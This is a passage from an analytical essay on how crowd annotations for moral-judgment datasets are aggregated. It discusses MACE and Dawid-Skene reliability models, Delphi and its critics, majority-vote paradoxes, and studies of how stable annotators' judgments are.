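*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) presents a widely used alternative, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation). It is designed to deal with "spammers", crowd workers who rush through tasks to maximise their pay. Some always choose the first answer and others choose at random.

In MACE, each annotator has a probability θ of trying on any given item. An annotator who tries gives the true label. One who doesn't try picks an answer from a personal distribution that is the same for every item, such as answering "wrong" 90% of the time. EM is again used to estimate θ and this distribution for each annotator, along with the true labels. If an annotator with θ = 0.6 guesses evenly between two answers when not trying, the expected share of correct answers is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

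Hovy and colleagues concede that workers who try do sometimes get things wrong. They assumed otherwise to keep the model simple, since a model with too many parameters can fit coincidences in the data. For moral judgments, the assumption oddly implies that anyone who gives an answer other than the true label was not trying.

### A minority that makes no mistakes

Suppose six annotators judge eight acts without making a careless mistake or misreading anything. A, B, C and D think an act is wrong if it breaks a promise or deceives someone. E and F think it is wrong if it leaves people worse off overall.

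| Act | A, B, C, D | E, F | Share voting "wrong" | Dawid–Skene probability of "wrong" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricks an aunt out of her savings | wrong | wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Promises to feed a neighbour's cat, then lets it starve | wrong | wrong | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancels on a friend who has plenty of other help moving house | wrong | not wrong | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Praises a dull speech to cheer up the speaker | wrong | not wrong | 0.67 | 0.99 |
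| Spends a bonus on a watch instead of giving it to charity | not wrong | wrong | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Refuses to lend a neighbour a ladder that is not in use | not wrong | wrong | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Returns a lost wallet | not wrong | not wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Keeps a promise to water a neighbour's plants | not wrong | not wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first round, the model estimates a reliability of 0.67 for E and F and 0.83 for the other four annotators, the same figures it estimated for the careless annotator and the attentive pair in the smaller table. In the next round, E and F drop to 0.50, which is chance level, while the other four rise to nearly 1.

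MACE treats E and F even more harshly. Its best-fitting value of θ for both is zero, which in the model means that they never tried on any of the eight acts and condemned the theft from the aunt by luck. The smoothing that Hovy and colleagues use would keep the estimate slightly above zero. One version of MACE also assumes in advance that annotators tend to try either nearly always or hardly ever, which makes intermediate estimates of θ less likely.

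Real annotators would rarely disagree on half of all items, so the penalty would usually be smaller, though just as undeserved. If the two principles conflicted on only one act in ten, evenly in both directions, Dawid and Skene's model would give E and F a reliability of 90%, and MACE would give them a θ of 0.8, as if they had guessed on a fifth of the items.

The model also turns a divided vote into near certainty. Four of the six annotators condemn cancelling on the friend, but after one round the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to "wrong". A developer who used this figure as a soft label would train another model to treat a two-to-one split as almost unanimous.

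This can also change the gold label. Different people judge different items in a crowdsourced dataset, so the promise might by chance go to E, F and A. Majority vote would then record "not wrong", but Dawid and Skene's model would record "wrong" once it has learned to give E and F's answers almost no weight. If the label is meant to represent the majority view of the whole pool, this is an improvement, because the label no longer depends on which annotators judged the item. It is not evidence that E and F were mistaken, though.

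Dawid and Skene's model goes wrong here because it assumes that all annotators are trying to report the same true label. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that, in this model, an item affects an annotator's response only through its true label, and annotators' errors are independent once that label is fixed. But E and F respond to the act's consequences, so they depart from the majority together. If they really were guessing evenly and independently, they would match each other on all eight acts only once in 256 times. The model doesn't use their agreement because it compares each annotator with the inferred truth, not with the other dissenters.

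Some models, such as GLAD, estimate the difficulty of each item as well as the ability of each annotator. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses GLAD as a standard comparison. GLAD could classify the four disputed acts as hard, and might then attribute some of E and F's disagreement to difficulty rather than low ability. But it treats a hard item as one whose correct answer people often miss, so it would still count the minority's answers as errors.

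### Whether separate groups repair it

A more promising fix is to allow each group its own true labels. In the example, a model with two groups could give A–D one set of labels and E and F another, which would make all six annotators perfectly reliable. The observed answers would be 256 times as probable as under the best single-truth model, but the two-group model needs eight more hidden labels.

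*NUTMEG* (2025) describes a model of this type. It estimates each annotator's competence and infers a separate label for each subpopulation. In tests on synthetic data, it recovered the different labels while still detecting spammers, even with few annotations per group. However, it groups annotators by background information such as demographics. That helps if E and F share a background that the others don't. If each principle has supporters in every background group, each group has its own consistent minority and the problem returns.

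A model could instead look for hidden groups in the answers, but this works only if there are enough dissenters and they judge enough of the same items. If F had not taken part, the answers would fit equally well with a single truth and E guessing at random, or with two truths and E following a private principle. Even with two dissenters, three shared items would be too few, because they would agree on all three one time in eight if both were guessing at random.

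A model that looks for groups could also make the opposite error and classify two spammers who always click "not wrong" as people who think everything is permissible, because they agree with each other perfectly. Even where the groups are real, the cancelled promise ends up with two labels, and anyone building a dataset that needs one label still has to choose between them.

### Language models as the annotators

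The same methods work when the annotators are AI systems. *Wisdom of Instruction-Tuned Language Model Crowds* (2023) used MACE to estimate the competence of language models on labelling tasks. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied a model related to Dawid and Skene's to moral judgments.

GPT-4o mini summarised 42,501 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole. Several language models then scored how acceptable the narrator's conduct was from 0 to 1, once under each of five approaches to ethics, including deontology and utilitarianism. The main experiment used four models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

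Each language model has two bell curves, cut off at 0 and 1, in place of a confusion matrix. One curve describes the scores the model gives to acts whose hidden label is "acceptable", and the other describes its scores for unacceptable acts. EM estimates the curves and the hidden labels together. A model whose curves are narrow and far apart has more influence on the estimated labels. In practice the curves were fairly close together, and even GPT-4o mini's scores averaged 0.66 for acceptable acts and 0.42 for unacceptable ones.

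Yuan and colleagues then used the F1 score to measure how well each language model agreed with the consensus. The score balances two rates: the share of acts labeled acceptable by the model that were also acceptable by consensus, and the share of acts acceptable by consensus that the model also labeled acceptable. GPT-4o mini scored 88.7 out of 100 on justice, while Llama 2 13B scored only 37.7 on deontology.

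These scores can show that one model disagrees with the others, but not that its moral judgment is worse. Each model also contributes to the consensus it is measured against. In *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation*, de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz (2026) use a similar measure with a majority vote of eleven language models, and argue that it avoids circularity because the consensus comes from all of them. This reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, since eleven models answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss would each match their own majority about 62% of the time. De-Marcos and colleagues could check their consensus against human labels on tasks such as sorting news stories by topic, where it did well, but there is no comparable check for contested moral items.

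The F1 scores also depend heavily on how neutral scores are classified. Yuan and colleagues normally treated them as "unacceptable". When they treated them as "acceptable" instead, Llama 2 13B's F1 score on deontology rose from 37.7 to 56.6 and GPT-3.5's from 56.5 to 78.3. Much of the apparent moral disagreement therefore came from forcing neutral scores to count as either acceptable or unacceptable.

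To test their method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model, Random01, that gave each dilemma a 0 or a 1 at random. With simple averaging, Random01 agreed with the consensus more closely than any real model did on all five approaches, because its extreme scores outweighed their moderate ones. With reliability weighting, the real models' agreement scores hardly changed and Random01's fell to between 42 and 56. This is good evidence that the method resists random noise, but the test reveals little about how it treats a model that consistently judges by a different principle, as E and F do.

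Yuan and colleagues say that they seek coherence, not moral truth. They also distinguish a plausible minority view from poor performance, which they describe as systematic divergence that probably comes from a conceptual misunderstanding. But a coherent minority view would also produce systematic divergence, and their model does not distinguish between the two.

They tried to correct the outlier by adjusting how Llama 2 13B represents the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism". Its F1 score on deontology rose from 37.7 to 59.0, which they take as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. The increase suggests that the consensus has a pattern a model can learn, but a model could learn a consistent prejudice in the same way.

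On 400 dilemmas, the models' consensus matched human annotators' verdicts 56% of the time for deontology and 61% for utilitarianism, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% and 78% on cases that the annotators had called totally moral or totally immoral. In one dilemma, a narrator trades away a games console bought for nephews who are neglecting school. Groups of annotators from Asia and Europe both accepted this, but the models' consensus was that it was wrong. Yuan and colleagues say that such departures from human judgment can offer valuable alternative perspectives, but they don't interpret Llama 2 13B's departures from the other models as favorably.

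### Why anyone should estimate reliability

It is still unsafe to treat every vote as a considered judgment. If three annotators in ten guess evenly between two answers, an act that every attentive person condemns gets a soft label of about 0.85 "wrong", and a model trained on that label learns that 15% of people defend the act. Guessing also turns a real 60/40 split into 57/43, which obscures the disagreement that soft labels are supposed to preserve.

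MACE is good at identifying unreliable workers. Hovy and colleagues tested it on three language tasks with expert answers. Its estimates of trustworthiness had correlations of 0.90 or 0.91 with workers' actual accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for a simple measure of how often each worker agreed with the others. The labels themselves improved only modestly over majority vote. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, MACE was right 93% of the time and majority vote 90%. On the order of events, the figures were 94% and 93%, and on word meanings both methods reached 99%. In simulations with many spammers, MACE needed fewer good annotators than majority vote to recover the correct labels.

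Those tasks had answers that experts could supply, so a worker who often departed from them was probably careless or confused. For moral datasets, it would be safer to estimate carefulness separately from moral opinion. Dataset makers could ask factual questions about the scenario, such as who was moving house, or include a few acts that hardly anyone would defend. E and F would pass both checks, while someone guessing between two answers would get ten such questions right about once in a thousand tries. Dataset makers could then remove anyone who failed and keep everyone else's answers to the contested items at full weight. These checks would still miss an attentive annotator who misread a single scenario.

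## Whether a majority can settle a moral question

Suppose a dataset maker has removed every careless annotator, and the vote on the broken promise is still three to two. All five people understood the scenario and meant what they answered. The dataset maker still has to choose one label, and the majority answer seems the least arbitrary choice. That leaves open whether three votes are a reason to think that cancelling was wrong.

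### Guessing the weight of an ox

The best-known criticism of this practice is of Delphi, a model that gives moral verdicts on short descriptions. Talat, Blix and colleagues replied to the Delphi paper in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) and extended their argument to similar systems in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They object that an average of moral judgments often just reflects the status quo, and that being average does not make a judgment correct.

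Most of Delphi's training labels came from one person each rather than from a vote, but training still averages people's judgments. A model of this kind learns to predict which answer a person would give. If 60% of the people who judged acts like the broken promise said "wrong", the model's expected training loss is lowest when it gives that answer a probability of 0.6. A user who sees only the most probable answer then reads "it's wrong" every time.

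Talat and colleagues compare using crowd judgments to settle moral questions with a contest to guess an ox's weight, in which the mean guess was very close to the true weight. They argue that treating the two alike is a category error, because morality has no single answer that anyone can verify, as they could the ox's weight.

One can accept the important part of this argument without deciding whether moral questions have answers. We know the crowd was good at guessing weights because somebody weighed the ox. Nobody can check a judgment about the cancelled promise that way, so there is no record of how often majorities are right about contested moral questions. Without such a record, a three-to-two vote is hard to interpret.

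Talat and colleagues consider discrimination against Roma unethical, though they point out that anti-Roma views are common in Europe and that the majority holds them in some areas. They also mention past defences of slavery, and quote John Stuart Mill on beliefs that everyone in one age holds and the next finds absurd. These examples show that majorities are fallible, but they are hard to square with the idea that morality is not the kind of thing one can get right. If the majority was wrong about slavery, there must have been some better standard than majority opinion.

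They also argue that ethics depends on debate, and that a model built from existing judgments amounts to "populism without democracy", because it relies on a majority without letting anyone take part or argue back. One of the two dissenters might have changed somebody's mind by mentioning that the friend had four other helpers. Counting votes leaves out this kind of discussion, and a bare verdict includes no reasons that anyone could dispute. The objection is fair for finished models, where no single training example accounts for an answer. It is weaker against a published dataset, since readers can look up an item and object to its label, at least if the maker is willing to change it.

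### Whether Delphi only describes opinion

Jiang and colleagues, who built Delphi, reply that its verdicts describe what people think, not how anyone should behave. They compare it to the World Values Survey, whose researchers have asked people about their moral views since 1981 without endorsing the answers.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) offers some independent support for this reading. It tested Delphi on reworded versions of standard morality questionnaires. Delphi ranked personal autonomy above community and religious considerations, and care and fairness above loyalty, roughly as earlier research would predict for young Americans. Because the questions were reworded, the scores are only loosely comparable with human ones. Still, if Delphi describes anyone's morality, it is probably that of people like its annotators.

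Delphi's output also differs from a survey result because it omits what share of people gave each answer and which population they came from. Someone who reads "it's wrong" about the promise cannot tell that two in five people disagreed.

Grading Delphi's answers doesn't by itself make it prescriptive, because a prediction of how annotators will vote can be accurate or inaccurate, like a weather forecast. But Jiang and colleagues didn't always grade an answer as a prediction. Talat and colleagues noticed that the original paper marked some outputs, including advice about drinking coffee during pregnancy, as "approximately correct" because three of its authors thought so, which doesn't show what the public thinks.

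Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 social and demographic identities to make statements such as "women have the right to equal pay", and counted each failure to affirm a right as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.30% when they asked about the world as it is. It fell to 0.68% after further training on annotations collected partly to fix such failures. They call the declaration and the majority-vote gold standard "prescriptive top-down constraints", and acknowledge that the declaration excludes the opinions of people who support slavery. Excluding those opinions seems a good decision to critics concerned only with description as well as to moral critics, but a polling organisation that found such opinions would publish them, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi not to express them.

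Delphi's developers also used it to steer another model. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote short stories one sentence at a time, offering five candidates for each new sentence. Delphi scored the story with each candidate added, and the system normally kept the version with the best balance of positive over negative judgment. Human raters thought these stories turned out better for the characters than stories chosen for their cheerful tone, with scores of 64.2 and 51.0. The system treats a prediction that people would call something bad as an instruction not to write it. This requires an extra premise, perhaps that stories for the general public should stay within what most readers accept. That premise may well be reasonable, but the annotators were not asked about it.

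Talat and colleagues go too far in saying that providing a moral judgment is normative regardless of context. A pollster who predicts that most respondents will call an act "wrong" isn't condemning the act. Delphi's output can serve as a description or a prescription, depending on how people use it, and in the story experiment its makers used it as a prescription.

### Rawls and revisable judgments

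Jiang and colleagues also appeal to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed collecting many people's judgments about particular cases, looking for the patterns they share, and stating those patterns as principles that apply to new cases. Because shared judgments can contain shared prejudices, he later argued that theory must "work from both ends", sometimes changing a principle to fit a firm judgment and sometimes revising a judgment to fit a principle. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium.

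In one objection to Delphi, Talat and colleagues say that conflicting judgments are useful for describing opinion, but that a moral system built from them would contradict itself. Jiang and colleagues reply that only the finished principles have to be consistent, and that the initial judgments can conflict because the method is meant to resolve those conflicts.

But Rawls's method also counts against treating those judgments as gold labels. Suppose the principle that best fits the clear cases is that a small promise may give way to a family occasion if nobody is left stranded. That principle would be a reason to reject the majority's verdict on the cancelled move. A test that marks the model wrong for reaching this conclusion leaves out the step in Rawls's procedure where people revise their judgments to fit their principles. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi does not resolve inconsistencies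 in the way these theories require, so Rawls gives them a reason to collect people's judgments but not to treat the most common one as final.

### What "wrong" means in three theories of morality

In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. They say existing attempts failed partly because of unexamined assumptions about metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. How much a majority vote matters depends heavily on those assumptions.

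Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. On this view, "wrong" could be the incorrect label even if all five annotators chose it, and their votes matter only as evidence. Under the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem, if each annotator is right 60% of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a three-to-two vote for "wrong" makes that label only 60% likely to be correct. A single annotator's vote would give the same probability, because the two dissenting votes cancel out two of the three. A unanimous vote would raise it to 88%.

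For a bigger panel of 100 people split 60 to 40, the same assumptions give odds of more than 3,000 to 1 that the 60 are right, but they rule out a prejudice that most people share. Jiang and colleagues suggest that realists might see averaging as a way to approach moral truth, as when many people guess the number of marbles in a jar. Averaging works if the guesses err in both directions. It would not remove the shared prejudices that worried Rawls, because they all err in the same direction.

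Relativists believe that an act is right or wrong only by the standards of some person or group. If a group's standard is whatever most of its members accept, a majority vote settles the question for that group, apart from sampling error. The dataset should then identify the group whose standard each label reflects, since an act could be wrong among American crowdworkers and acceptable elsewhere. This view makes moral reform hard to explain, because the first people to oppose an accepted practice would be mistaken by definition. It also leaves open which standard applies when the people involved come from groups that disagree. If standards instead belong to individuals, annotators who disagree may all be right by their own standards, and no single gold label would be correct for all of them.

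*What should AI see?* (2022) examines how public opinion might guide what an AI system perceives. It cautions that following the moral intuitions of individuals or regions may lead to relativism, while following those of the majority may systematically disadvantage vulnerable minorities.

A third position, reasonable pluralism, is that careful people can reasonably disagree about some moral questions. If the promise is such a case, the three-to-two vote doesn't show that the two were mistaken, and neither would a vote of 300 to 200. The votes may still help identify reasonable answers, since a view that many attentive people hold deserves consideration. They can't be the only test, because many people also hold anti-Roma views. A benchmark built on this position would accept either answer about the promise and could still mark a model wrong for defending an unprovoked assault.

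A majority vote can settle a moral question only under the version of relativism that defines right and wrong by majority opinion. A realist needs some reason to trust the voters, and a pluralist can use the votes mainly to learn which answers deserve consideration.

LaCroix and Luccioni prefer to talk about values rather than ethics, because values always belong to someone. This wording would more accurately describe what the votes in many datasets can support, but a developer who wants to know whether a model gives good moral advice still has to decide whose values should count.

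LaCroix and Luccioni's claim that an ethics benchmark is impossible seems too strong. A realist or pluralist who is confident that torturing people for fun is wrong can test whether a model classifies it as wrong. LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that real situations vary too much for a benchmark to work, even if their view of the nature of ethics is mistaken. That is a good reason not to certify a model as ethical just for passing a test of clear cases, but the test could still expose serious faults.

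Objections to majority labels are more persuasive for moral dilemmas. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Philosophers compare such cases to find out what could make it permissible to sacrifice one person for five in one case but not in the other. Scoring each case separately against a gold label leaves out this comparison.

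### Majorities that contradict themselves

Majority voting can produce answers that cannot all be right, even when each annotator's answers are consistent with one another.

Suppose three annotators agree that cancelling was wrong if and only if the promise was binding and nothing excused breaking it, but they disagree about whether those conditions hold.

| Annotator | Was the promise binding? | Was there no excuse? | Was cancelling wrong? |
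|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Ben thinks the sister's concert was a good excuse. Chloe thinks it wasn't, but she took the offer of help as a casual remark rather than a promise. Most of the group therefore think the promise was binding, most think nothing excused breaking it, and most think breaking it wasn't wrong. This inconsistency is an example of the discursive dilemma, which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have written about.

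Adding annotators may make majority votes contradict each other more often. If 60% of the public accept each of two conditions and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% accept both. A majority of three random annotators would then accept each condition but reject the combination about 12% of the time, and a very large crowd would do so almost every time.

A dataset maker can avoid the contradiction by asking only about the conclusion, which gives "not wrong", or by asking about the two conditions and deriving the conclusion, which gives "wrong". Both methods use majority vote, so choosing majority vote doesn't determine the label. Asking only about the conclusion keeps the majority's verdict, but Ben and Chloe reached it for incompatible reasons. Deriving the conclusion from the conditions gives a clear justification for a verdict that two of the three people reject.

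This also complicates the reply that theory can sort out inconsistent judgments, because each of these annotators is consistent. The contradiction appears when someone counts the votes on each question separately, and tracing its source requires keeping each person's answers together.

Comparisons between acts can go wrong in a similar way. Imagine that three annotators rank three acts from worst to least bad:

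- Ana: cancelling on the friend, lying about the reason, gossiping about the friend
- Ben: lying, gossiping, cancelling
- Chloe: gossiping, cancelling, lying

Ana and Chloe think cancelling is worse than lying. Ana and Ben think lying is worse than gossiping. Ben and Chloe think gossiping is worse than cancelling. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle, so majority vote doesn't identify a worst act.

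When majority labels form a cycle, with act A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, a model that gives each act a single badness score can match at most two of the three labels, however good its judgment is. If all rankings were equally likely, three annotators would produce such a cycle one time in 18. Real rankings are usually more alike, so cycles should be rarer, but they can't be identified in a dataset that collects each comparison from different people.

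### Voting when something has to be decided

The argument for voting is stronger when people have to act. A self-driving car about to crash will do something even if philosophers haven't agreed on what it should do. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu et al., 2018) proposes letting the public's preferences decide when there are no agreed principles to apply. It uses about 18 million choices made by 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors two possible outcomes of a crash and asked which they preferred.

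Their method describes each outcome as a list of features and estimates how much weight each person gives each feature. It then averages the weights across people, and the car would choose the outcome with the higher weighted total. Unlike a vote on each case, this gives an answer for crashes that nobody has judged. The resulting ranking also can't contain a cycle, because each outcome gets a single score.

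Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how this method affects minorities. They imagined two groups, each with uniform preferences, and represented each group's weights as a vector. If the possible outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, the groups disagree on half of all choices when their vectors are at right angles, and on every choice when their vectors point in opposite directions.

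The averaged arrow lies between the two. Take a minority of 40% at right angles to the majority. The average is tilted away from the majority's arrow by the angle whose tangent is 0.4/0.6, or about 34 degrees out of 90. The minority therefore wins 34/90 of the disputes, or about 37%, slightly less than its share of the population. The same geometry gives these results for other cases:

| Angle between the groups | Choices in dispute | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
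|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% | 12% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% | 6% |

Minorities fare worst where they disagree most with the majority. They still fare better under this approach than under the usual way of making gold labels, which is to take a separate majority vote on each item. In that case, a 40% minority whose members all vote the same way is outvoted on every item where it disagrees with the other 60%.

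Averaging stops being better for the minority if people exaggerate. Because the majority has more weight, it can always report preferences that pull the average back to its true position. In the 60/40 example, it would report an arrow about 42 degrees further from the minority's than its real one. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable result, meaning that each group settles on one report and neither could gain by changing its own. Sometimes there is no stable result. Paid annotators have little reason to exaggerate, but visitors to a public website might if they expected real cars to follow their answers.

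One alternative, known as random dictatorship, is to pick a person at random and follow that person's preferences. A 40% minority would then win 40% of disputes on average, and nobody could gain by lying about their preferences. Feffer and colleagues discuss this method but warn that it has serious shortcomings of its own. A dataset maker could use it by choosing one of the five annotators' answers at random. This would give each outlook its fair share of the labels over the whole dataset, but it wouldn't show whether cancelling was wrong.

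The same distinction applies to voting, but it is easier to miss there because a majority can sometimes also be evidence. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on Noothigattu and colleagues' proposal and looks for voting methods that come close to an "approximate" ground-truth ethical principle. That goal requires evidence that the voters tend to be right. Voting simply as a fair way to decide doesn't require that evidence, though it has other requirements.

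A majority vote can give the losing side a reason to follow a rule they think is bad, but most moral datasets don't come from that kind of vote. Suppose five flatmates vote three to two that anyone who offers to help with a move must give a day's notice before cancelling. The two who lost have a reason to follow the rule because they knew what they were voting on, had a chance to persuade the others, and can raise it again next month. The annotators behind most moral datasets had no such chance to persuade each other or reopen the question. They judged scenarios for a fee or commented on strangers' quarrels, usually without knowing what system would learn from their answers, and the people who would use that system had no vote.

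A developer could do better by letting the people affected by a system vote on how it should behave, after giving them time to discuss the question. The vote could justify a rule such as "tell users that cancelling was wrong". A model that gave a different answer would break that rule, but its answer about the promise might still be correct.

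## What studies of annotators show about error and real disagreement

The last section assumed that the two dissenters on the broken promise had understood the scenario and meant their answers. A dataset maker who sees only a three-to-two vote doesn't know whether they did. One dissenter may have misread who cancelled on whom, and the other may think family comes first.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates label errors from human label variation, which can arise when the text is ambiguous, the annotator is unsure, people really disagree, or several answers are correct. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the answers cannot all be correct. Her category is a little broader than label variation as defined earlier, since it includes ambiguous text. Ambiguous text is better treated separately for moral scenarios, because clarifying the scenario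 may remove the variation.

Plank describes separating errors from real variation as an important open challenge. It helps to check whether annotators give the same answer later, whether the split persists when many more people answer, whether the dissenters have something in common, and whether they stand by their answers after rereading the item or discussing it.

### Asking the same person again

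An annotator who clicked "not wrong" by accident will probably click "wrong" if asked again next week, but one who chose it because they think family comes first will probably give the same answer.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by features such as years of life to be gained and time on the waiting list. The larger of their two studies analysed answers from 52 people, who judged 60 pairs of patients per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

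Three of these six pairs were easy. Over 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and people departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time. The other three were contested, with splits ranging from 53/47 to 72/28, and people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14% of the time. Stray clicks should be about equally common on easy and contested pairs, so they can explain only about one percentage point of that 12 to 14%. Misreading is harder to rule out, because overlooking one number could reverse someone's answer on a contested pair but rarely on an easy one.

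The published averages and standard deviations also allow a rough estimate of how often two answers to the same contested pair differed. The rate was about a fifth when both answers came from the same person and 40 to 50% when they came from different people. These rates would be equal if nobody had a settled view and everyone answered by tossing the same weighted coin, so at least half of the disagreement on these pairs seems to come from lasting differences between people. The group was small, though, and fairly careful, since the researchers recruited people with good records on the survey platform and discarded any session in which someone failed an attention check.

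Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then used the weights to calculate a total for each patient. People changed their answers more often when the two patients' totals were close. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10, which looks more like hesitation than carelessness.

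*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study using the same kind of kidney choices. It analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. This sample leaves out the two thirds of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks but dropped out before a third session.

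Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make their later answers better, or they may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier answers better. The researchers conclude that people's choices alone, even over several sessions, can't show which explanation is right, and that future studies should also collect people's reasons.

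As with kidneys, people's judgments about sacrificial dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, can change over time. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people about the same dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. According to Boerstler and colleagues, 8 to 20% of participants changed their answer about whether the agent should sacrifice some people to save others. Imperfect Cognitions' *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), a summary of the study, reports that retest correlations for these dilemmas did not stand out from those of other moral questionnaires. This suggests that the instability isn't due to philosophers having designed the dilemmas to be hard.

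A changed answer is therefore weak evidence of a label error. Someone torn about the promise might answer "wrong" today and "not wrong" next week without considering either answer a mistake. Because that person has no settled view, a soft label that counts one of those answers as a full vote overstates how firmly people disagree.

Consistent answers can also mislead, because people may remember what they said before or misread the question the same way again. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study that used general survey questions, found that two-week retest correlations (2024) were higher than the questions' estimated reliability, and named memory as one possible reason. As an example of repeated misreading, if a badly placed pronoun makes it seem that the friend cancelled, the same reader may misunderstand it every time.

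Dataset makers can check how consistent annotators are by giving them a few items twice. Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2022) did this in *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling*, where annotators sorted Slovenian tweets into four levels, from acceptable to violent. Annotators matched their own earlier label 88% of the time and another annotator's label 79% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79 for self-agreement and 0.60 for agreement between annotators. Annotators disagreed with themselves a little more than half as often as they disagreed with each other. Without the repeated tweets, all of the disagreement between annotators could have been mistaken for differences of opinion.

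### Asking many more people

Small panels can split by accident. If each annotator makes a mistake one time in ten, a panel of five will still split three to two about 7% of the time on an act that they all condemn. With 50 annotators, about five would make a mistake, and the same split, with 20 voting "not wrong", would be practically impossible. Collecting more answers is therefore a good way to check whether a split is accidental.

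The best model for separating error from real disagreement comes from language inference, a task unrelated to morality in which annotators read one sentence and judge whether a second one follows from it. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets and showed each to 50 people. People rated each pair on a slider from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true) instead of choosing a label. The researchers removed workers whose answers correlated unusually poorly with everyone else's or who gave too few usable ratings. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

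Their test relies on what noise should look like. If a pair has one true rating and people miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve around it. A harder pair would have a wider curve, but still only one peak. If people fall into two camps, there should be two peaks. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski proceeded in three steps:

1. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings chosen at random.
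2. They fitted two models to the remaining ratings, one with a single bell curve and one that could combine several.
3. They checked which model gave the ten unseen ratings a higher probability.

The third step, testing the models on new people's ratings, matters because a model with more curves can always fit the first set of ratings at least as well, even if it is only fitting coincidences. A second peak that also predicts the new ratings is probably real. For 20% of the pairs, the second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Where the two models differed, the one with several curves usually predicted the unseen ratings better. For one of these pairs, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Most pairs had a single peak, so an average or majority label is a reasonable summary of their ratings.

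They also converted the larger crowd's slider positions into categories and compared the majority view with the datasets' original labels. The two matched on only 65 to 79% of the pairs, depending on the dataset. The change of format must explain some of the mismatches, but the result is still a reason for caution about gold labels from small panels.

Disagreement rose when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave people more context. They were testing whether people disagreed because the sentences lacked context and each reader filled the gaps differently. The variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people saw single words, 0.41 when they saw whole sentences and 0.56 when they saw full paragraphs. Longer texts are also more tiring, which alone could increase the variance, and the researchers call the experiment exploratory. Their measure of separate camps rose between words and sentences but hardly changed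 between sentences and paragraphs. For a moral scenario, this suggests that adding details might not reduce a split, because a detail such as the concert being the sister's first would give people one more thing to weigh differently.

The method would work well for moral judgments if annotators used a scale. Suppose 50 people answer yes or no about the promise and still split 60/40. They might hold two opposed views, or nearly all of them might think cancelling was borderline and have chosen a side only because they had to. Ratings on a slider from "completely fine" to "very wrong" would have two peaks in the first case and one peak near the middle in the second.

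Even two clear peaks in the ratings don't prove that annotators disagree morally, because a badly worded scenario will divide the next 50 readers in the same way as the first 50. Using a large crowd therefore helps rule out random mistakes much more than shared misreadings.

### Whether the dissenters have something in common

Random errors should be unrelated to annotators' beliefs. If people who put loyalty first consistently excuse the cancelled promise and people who put fairness first condemn it, carelessness is a poor explanation for their disagreement.

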